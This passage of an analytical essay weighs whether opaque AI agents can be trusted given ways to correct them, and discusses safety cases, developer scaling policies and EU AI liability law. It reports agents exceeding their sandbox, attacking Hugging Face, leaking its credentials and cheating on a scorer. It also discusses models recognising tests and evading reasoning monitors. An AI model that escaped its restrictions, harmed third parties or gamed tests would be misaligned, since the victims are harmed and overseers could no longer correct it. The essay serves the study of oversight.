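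Their investigation also did not cover where the behaviour came from. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour, and whether a developer's fixes address the root cause. So far, the information on both questions comes mainly from OpenAI's own statements.

### Was opacity to blame?

Someone who holds the elimination view could argue that these incidents show that opacity is intolerable in such capable agents. OpenAI trained a model with a growing tendency to go beyond its task and discovered this only afterwards. The agents then attacked a company partly because of a false belief about a scorer, which nobody had predicted. They also kept finding new ways around their restrictions. Engineers who calculate a drone's safe set can assume that the wind won't seek out their mistakes, but these agents were searching for weaknesses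 in the sandbox.

The other reading is that familiar failures of isolation, monitoring and reporting caused the break-ins. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*, California's attorney general says the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI ran models it knew were dangerous without adequate supervision in a flawed test environment. That is one side's case in a lawsuit, but OpenAI's own report supports much of it. Agents that should have been isolated shared a service and a set of credentials, and staff let the test continue after seeing agents misuse the service.

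The scoring may have been another ordinary mistake. Financiarul reports an analysis by the computer scientist Brad Knox and two co-authors, who found that an agent got the same failing score whether it admitted that it could not solve a task or was caught cheating. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores 0, and an agent has a 5% chance of cheating undetected. Cheating then scores 0.05 on average, while admitting failure scores 0. A penalty of more than about 0.053 for being caught would make honesty the better choice, since 0.05 × 1 − 0.95 × 0.053 is about zero. If the chance of cheating undetected were 50%, the penalty would have to be greater than 1. People can find this fault in the scoring without looking inside a network, but fixing it for one test wouldn't necessarily remove habits that the agents had learned in training.

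Knowledge of the model's internals could have helped at least twice. If OpenAI had found during training that the model tended to attack the systems around it, it could have corrected the tendency or kept the model out of this test. On 27 June, clear evidence of what the agents were trying to do might have persuaded the on-call staff to stop them. But in both cases, OpenAI could have learned much of this by reading what the agents wrote. It could also have tested for the tendency beforehand, as it did after the incident. In those later tests, using the instructions and software from OpenAI's public products reduced the tendency by a factor of more than 100.

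OpenAI claims that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents were open about their plans. However, OpenAI designed the system after it knew what to look for. It also doesn't report how many false alarms the system would have raised, which matters because a monitor that flagged every run would also have caught the attack. An alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, didn't prevent it, so OpenAI also has to show that its staff will act on alerts.

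The second reading explains the July attack better. OpenAI repeatedly failed to correct errors in time even though it already had the information to do so, and that isn't evidence that timely correction was impossible. The first reading is still right that OpenAI could not predict what its agents would try. That is a good reason to require much stronger isolation and much faster correction for agents that can find unknown flaws in their restrictions.

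OpenAI's new procedure asks staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes of an alert that it is a false alarm. If California's account of 20 September is right, OpenAI detected the problem quickly but took about two hours to stop it, four times that limit. If an alert had come at the first intrusion, a two-hour response would have stopped the July agents well before they gained administrator-level access at Hugging Face. But it would not have kept Hugging Face's credentials secret, because the agents posted the first of them to their message board 26 minutes after first obtaining the company's internal data.

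## Who must prove what: safety cases and European liability law

Under OpenAI's new 30-minute rule, staff with the same information as on 27 June might pause the test instead of letting it continue, because the rule shifts the burden of proof. The burden of proof determines who must show what, and to which standard, before people delegate to a system or after it has caused harm.

Nobody can verify most neural networks, but the tolerance view instead requires proof that people will find the errors and correct them in time. This claim concerns people and institutions as well as software, and political philosophers have long argued about a similar one.

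### Rulers whom people can remove

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper objected to Plato's question of who should rule. Any rulers may turn out to be bad or incompetent, so Popper asked how institutions could stop such rulers from doing too much damage. He answered that people must be able to replace them without violence. Sam (2026) calls this Popper's criterion in *The Cost of Bad Rulers*. Countries can meet this criterion in different ways. The British Parliament can remove a prime minister by a vote of no confidence, while in the United States the president, Congress and the courts check one another.

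Under this criterion, someone has to establish before a candidate takes office that voters will be able to remove her. She doesn't have to prove that she will govern well, and voters don't have to understand how she thinks. The same reasoning would excuse an AI developer from explaining a network if the developer can show that people will be able to take the work away from it.

Sam would also consider how hard it is to replace a ruler, even when nobody uses violence. Sam doesn't discuss AI, but the same point applies to it. Suppose a company lets an agent handle its payroll and dismisses the five clerks who used to do it. The company can still switch the agent off, but then nobody gets paid. Sam gives parents as an example of rulers who are very hard to replace, and concludes that they should use their authority with restraint. The equivalent for an agent that is hard to replace would be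 to give it a narrower scope.

Hanazawa applies a related idea to AI in *Lessons from the Invention of Law*. The essay, written in dialogue with the AI model Claude, offers an argument rather than evidence. It starts from the claim that nobody can definitively specify correct values, so developers should aim for AI whose judgements people can object to and correct. Hanazawa uses law as the model. Legal systems once protected slavery and denied women the vote, but people could later change them. Hanazawa thinks this was possible because nobody held overwhelming power and people had ways to object.

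Popper's criterion therefore works only if the governed can recognise that their rulers have failed and still have the power to act on it. Hanazawa worries that AI could weaken both conditions at once, because it can select the information people see, decide which objections deserve attention, help judge those objections and draft the new rules. People might then believe they are correcting the system when they no longer can. Something like this could already happen on a small scale, since the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied on a model that had taken part in it.

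### A ruler much cleverer than the ruled

An agent might be so much more capable than people that they can't tell when it has failed. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government assume "cognitive comparability", meaning that those who govern and those they govern have roughly equal minds. The assumption has gone unnoticed because it has always been true.

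Rost discusses a theory by the philosopher Joseph Raz that is close to the tolerance view. According to Raz, an authority is legitimate when following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. They don't need to understand its reasoning, only to assess its track record, but Raz limits this to cases where they can do so independently. A patient can tell whether her mood has improved on lithium, but a government that follows an AI's 40-year pension plan can't tell in year three whether a bad result is a mistake or a sacrifice that will bring benefits later.

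Rost sets out six requirements for anyone who governs, such as being accountable and accepting correction, and applies them to a hypothetical superintelligent AI with limited authority, which fails four of them. Better institutions could probably fix two of the failures, which concern the limits of the AI's authority and how well the arrangement holds up under stress. The other two seem harder to fix: citizens couldn't follow the reasons for the AI's decisions, and they would be permanently at the mercy of something more capable than they are.

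Rost also finds that normally independent checks start to fail together when the gap in capability is very large. A central bank answers to legislators, courts and journalists, and one of these may notice what the others miss. But three overseers are hardly better than one if none of them can follow what an AI is doing.

One reply is that people can often check work they couldn't have done themselves. Someone who could never write a fast sorting program can still see whether a list is in order. This reply works for tasks whose results people can check, but drawing up a pension plan isn't one of them. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, seem to accept part of the objection. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded human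 understanding, and they propose limits on how far AI may surpass humans. The objection means that anyone who relies on correction has to show that people can recognise the errors, which gets harder as systems improve. It doesn't refute the tolerance view for today's systems.

### The parts of a safety case

Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power normally present this kind of proof in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced models use them to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. Anthropic's *safety cases*, a set of sketches from 2024, acknowledges that a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably out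 of reach. Anthropic wanted an argument that others can check, ideally one that puts an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. A full safety case could run to hundreds of pages.

A safety case begins with a main claim about a particular system, use and environment. An argument breaks this into smaller claims, and evidence supports each of them. The case should also state its assumptions and answer the most serious objections. In the example of the invoice-paying agent, a small program blocks any payment that would take the day's total above €10,000. The main claim might be that fraud will cost the company at most €30,000 before someone stops it.

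| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The program enforces the daily limit | A proof about the program's code |
| The agent can't alter or bypass the program | Separate hardware, and failed attempts by testers to break in |
| Staff notice fraud and stop payments within three days | Records of how quickly they caught fake invoices planted by an auditor |

None of this evidence is about how the agent works inside, but the case is only as strong as its weakest part. For example, if one planted invoice went unnoticed for nine days, the company would have to raise its limit on the loss to €90,000 or check payments more often.

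A safety case can also fail because its main claim is the wrong one. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes a hiring system that predicts how long applicants would stay in a job. An employer reads a low score as a lack of diligence and rejects the applicant. Even very accurate predictions wouldn't show that the system measures diligence, because people also leave jobs where they are treated badly. More records of the same kind wouldn't settle which explanation is right. Transparency wouldn't either, because someone could follow every step of the calculation and still not know why people had left.

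Mukundan and colleagues therefore want institutions to prepare a "Validity Case" for any claim about a person that leads to a serious decision. The institution would state the claim, the evidence for it and the limits of its use. It would also say what happens if the evidence proves inadequate, which could include reconsidering past decisions. They accept that a system can meet this burden. For example, a program that detects a diabetic eye disease in photographs has a clearly defined target with visible signs. If it agrees with specialists' judgements, that is evidence that it detects the disease, but not that it should decide who gets treatment.

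### What a clean test record proves

Most safety cases for opaque systems depend partly on test results, so it matters how much a good result can show. Suppose a system fails in a share p of cases. If the trials are independent and representative of real use, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with a clean record, we ask which value of p would make such a record only 5% likely:

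(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be much lower, but the trials don't show that. One failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 1 in 630.

The bound also assumes that the developer reports every attempt. A system that fails once in 1,000 cases has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 trials. If the developer makes a trivial change after each failed attempt and starts again, the chance that at least one of ten versions passes is about 40%. A regulator who sees only the successful attempt would be misled, so the developer's burden of proof should include disclosing the failed ones.

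Suppose next that a corrector reviews the system's work and misses 1% of the errors. If it is equally likely to miss any error, the bound on uncorrected failures is 1% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. Testing the system alone would take 300,000 trials to establish that bound, so correction seems to greatly reduce the testing needed.

But the corrector may be unable to detect certain kinds of error. If it can't detect 20% of errors and misses 1% of the rest, it misses 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 20.8% of all errors. That makes the bound about 21 times worse than if it missed only 1% of all errors.

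| Errors the corrector can't see | Errors it misses in total | Bound on uncorrected failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5% | 5.95% | About 1 in 17,000 |
| 20% | 20.8% | About 1 in 4,800 |
| 50% | 50.5% | About 1 in 2,000 |

Making the corrector more careful hardly helps. If it couldn't see 20% of errors, the bound would still be 1 in 5,000 even if it caught all the others. Adding a second corrector with the same blind spot wouldn't improve this. But if the second corrector's misses were independent of the first's, the two together would miss only about 4.3% of errors, and the bound would be roughly 1 in 23,000. This is the statistical reason for using a monitor from a different model family, and why Rost's finding that checks fail together is so worrying.

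The 1% figure needs evidence too. By the same formula, a tester would have to give the corrector about 300 errors and see it catch them all. If these were a fair sample of the system's real errors, a corrector blind to 20% of them would miss about 62, and the tester would almost certainly notice. Blind spots go undetected mostly because testers plant the errors they can think of, which may not be the errors the system makes. A better test is to have someone check a random sample of the system's real outputs by a different method, though this takes a lot of checking when errors are rare.

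### Tests that the model recognises

These calculations also assume that the system behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Unlike a lithium tablet, a language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested. Suppose a model identifies 80% of the 3,000 trials as likely tests and behaves well whenever it does so. Only the other 600 trials are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't detect a test, so the bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200. If the model identifies every trial as a likely test, no number of trials can provide evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't detect one.

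The example is plausible, given how often OpenAI's models wrote that they suspected a test. Discarding the trials in which a model mentions its suspicion isn't enough, because a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. The trials that arouse no suspicion may also be those in which the model had little reason to misbehave.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it expects to be able to argue that its models won't commit serious sabotage, but it gives no guarantee, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds for blocking models, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

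Looking inside a model could be especially useful here, because a probe that detected when the model represents a trial as a likely test would help show which trials count as evidence. Anthropic plans to include interpretability in its assessments of how its models tend to behave. Developers would then be using interpretability to support a claim about reliability, without having to understand the whole network.

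### What two developers ask of themselves

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that structured safety documents should be required before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

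卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure in more detail. The documents have to cover training against misaligned behaviour, containment in sandboxes, and live monitoring. Another staff member then looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. The case goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone discovers a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company has to begin its plan for pausing all affected runs.

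A priority alert that nobody acknowledges in time pauses the run automatically. This shifts the burden of proof, because the run no longer continues by default. But the pause would not have stopped the test on 27 June, because staff did respond to that alert. The rule about invalidated cases would have been more useful, because any safety case for ExploitGym would presumably have relied on the agents being isolated, and the responders had found that they weren't.

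The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express points out, so they did not apply to ExploitGym, which was an evaluation. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the company's new system for stopping such jobs, which cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system itself breaks down, it blocks all the jobs it controls. The system makes correction much faster, but only after people or monitors have decided to intervene.

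OpenAI now also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that several layers of protection reduce dependence on any one of them. How much they reduce it depends on whether they fail independently. A model that can hide its intentions in its written reasoning might pass its alignment tests and also evade the monitor that reads the reasoning.

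Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, takes a different approach. It sets out an industry-wide standard under which developers should make "a strong argument" that their systems will not cause certain catastrophes. For sabotage by AI systems, developers could cite restrictions on what the systems can access, tests showing that they can't commit irreversible sabotage, monitoring, and evidence that they have no tendency to deceive. In the early stages, the argument may rest mainly on what the systems can't do. Once AI does much of the research behind a risk assessment, Anthropic wants analysts to consider that AI may have manipulated the evidence.

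However, Anthropic doesn't promise to meet this standard on its own. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. Version 3.0 requires a delay only when Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors in developing a highly capable model, or when all the competitors with such models have strong protections and Anthropic's are weaker. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. That may be true, but under this policy Anthropic could fail to make a strong argument and still go ahead.

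Anthropic does commit itself to disclosure. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on the danger that remains after its precautions and whether the benefits justify that danger. It must get outside review only if the report covers highly capable models and the public version omits information an outside researcher would need. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. In April, Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, according to the company's list of changes. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July.

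| | OpenAI's training guidelines | Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer has to show | That training, containment and monitoring make the run safe enough | How much risk remains, and why the benefits justify it |
| When | Before starting or continuing a run | Every three to six months, with updates for more capable models |
| Who challenges the argument | A colleague who writes a dissenting report | Internal reviewers, and outside ones in some cases |
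| Who decides | Senior leaders, each with a veto | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| What happens if it isn't convincing | The run stops | A delay in two competitive situations |

OpenAI's rule is stricter on paper, because a failed argument stops the work. But both companies have their own staff judge the argument, and both have a lot to lose by stopping. Popper would have recognized this problem, since rulers who decide for themselves whether they have failed seldom give up power.

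Anthropic itself thinks third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate. Altman and Brockman likewise propose common standards, under which companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass set levels of capability. For the first level, the criteria would focus on how well people can monitor the model. But InfoCom reports that the proposal leaves open how the standards would be enforced, and that outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published for its preferred measure of capability.

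### European duties before anything goes wrong

The European Union has gone further in writing such duties into law. Its AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and the courts. Five of its articles, as adopted in 2024, are largely about making errors visible and correctable:

- **Article 12** requires providers to build systems that automatically log events, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system works.
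- **Article 13** requires enough transparency for deployers, the organisations that use a system, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Providers must supply instructions that cover its accuracy, its limits and foreseeable risks.
- **Article 14** requires a design that people can effectively oversee. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, override it and stop it.
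- **Article 19** requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months.
- **Article 26** requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to monitor the system, and to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

None of these articles requires anyone to follow a network's steps from input to output. Although Article 13 uses the word "transparent", a provider could comply without knowing what any individual neuron does, as long as deployers can interpret and use the output properly. In this respect the Act is much closer to the tolerance view than to the elimination view. Mukundan and colleagues point out that Article 10 also covers assumptions about what the training data measure, and an assumption of this kind is the problem with the employer's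 claim about diligence.

Compliance with the human oversight duty is the hardest to prove. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that a system's output doesn't show whether its overseer could have overridden it, and that this ability declines when the system performs well. Regulators can check that a company assigned and trained an overseer, but this is poor evidence that the overseer would notice a mistake. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee ligament injuries from scans. When they worked with AI, deferring to it accounted for 45.5% of their errors.

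A company could test an overseer directly by inserting wrong outputs at random and counting how many she rejects. If she caught all of 300 representative errors, she would probably miss no more than 1% of such errors. Repeating the test would show whether her attention was declining.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The high-risk rules for uses such as hiring and credit were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Even then, providers of most systems in the first group can assess their own compliance without an outside body. Providers will bear the legal burden of proof before deployment, but they will often also be the first to judge whether they have met it.

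### European liability after harm

A person injured by an opaque AI system ordinarily has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury. She has little chance of proving either if even the developer cannot explain the system's output. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help with such problems of evidence, but withdrew it in 2025, as Bauer notes. That leaves the new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, which treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date.

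The claimant still starts with the burden of proving the defect, the damage and the link between them, but Articles 9 and 10 reduce it in several ways. Suppose diagnostic software rates a pneumonia patient with asthma as low-risk, her doctor sends her home, and she suffers lasting lung damage.

She first presents enough facts to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate and with trade secrets protected. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the software was defective. The court also presumes a defect if she shows that the software broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Once the AI Act's rules apply, a breach of them could therefore help her.

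Even with the evidence, she may find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. Article 10(4) then requires the court to presume the defect, the causal link or both if she shows that they are likely. The directive's recitals mention the case of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. She might succeed by showing that the software rates asthma patients as low-risk far more often than their illness justifies, without an expert having to examine the network's internals.

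The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that the doctor entered the wrong patient's data. But a manufacturer that can't explain its own software may find it hard to prove that the software wasn't at fault. The directive thus allows companies to sell opaque products but shifts some of the burden of opacity from the injured person to the company. This seems fair, since the company chose the design and can test it. It also gives companies a financial reason to keep good records and perhaps to invest in interpretability, whichever view of opacity is right.

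The protection has large gaps. One wrong output doesn't make a product defective, because the test is whether it provides the safety that people are entitled to expect, and no diagnostic method is perfect. Manufacturers can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. A supporter of the elimination view could fairly object that the defence rewards opacity, since the faults that are hardest to discover may go uncompensated.

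The directive also compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and loss of private data. An applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring system can't use it to claim her lost salary, and a company like Hugging Face can't claim under it at all.

Logs may be deleted before someone needs them. The AI Act's minimum for keeping them is six months, but a cancer that screening missed may not come to light for two years, and injured people generally have three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The Act also requires a retention period that suits the system's purpose, so a provider of mammography software should arguably keep its logs much longer than six months, but it would be safer for the law to say so explicitly.

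Contracts could fill some of the gaps. Bauer considers a provider that promises to have capable people standing by in case its AI fails. Clients can't see whether this is true, but the provider could back its promise by agreeing to pay if the work fails. If a failure costs the client €100,000 and the client can prove only half of all failures, the payment would have to be €200,000 to cover the loss on average. A client that checks the work with a model related to the one that produced it may miss some failures because the two models share blind spots. If the client could then prove only 40% of failures, the payment would have to be €250,000. Courts may refuse to enforce a payment so far above the actual loss, and Bauer knows of none that has yet accepted the preservation of human expertise as a reason to enforce one. Bauer's analysis is theoretical, but it shows that correlated errors can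 weaken legal remedies as well as technical ones.

### What the tolerance view still has to prove

Someone who wants to delegate to an opaque system doesn't have to explain the network, but still has to show that:

1. People can recognise an error without relying on the system's own account of what it did.
2. The system's error rate is below a stated limit in trials that resemble real use, including the failed attempts, and there is good reason to think the system doesn't behave differently when tested.
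3. The corrector catches the errors that the system really makes, including kinds that nobody thought to plant.
4. Whoever identifies an error has the authority and the means to stop the system, even if it resists, and can manage without it.
5. The people affected can bear the harm that could build up before anyone intervenes, including whatever is irreversible.
6. The records will last long enough for an injured person to use them, and someone will compensate her for the errors that escape correction.
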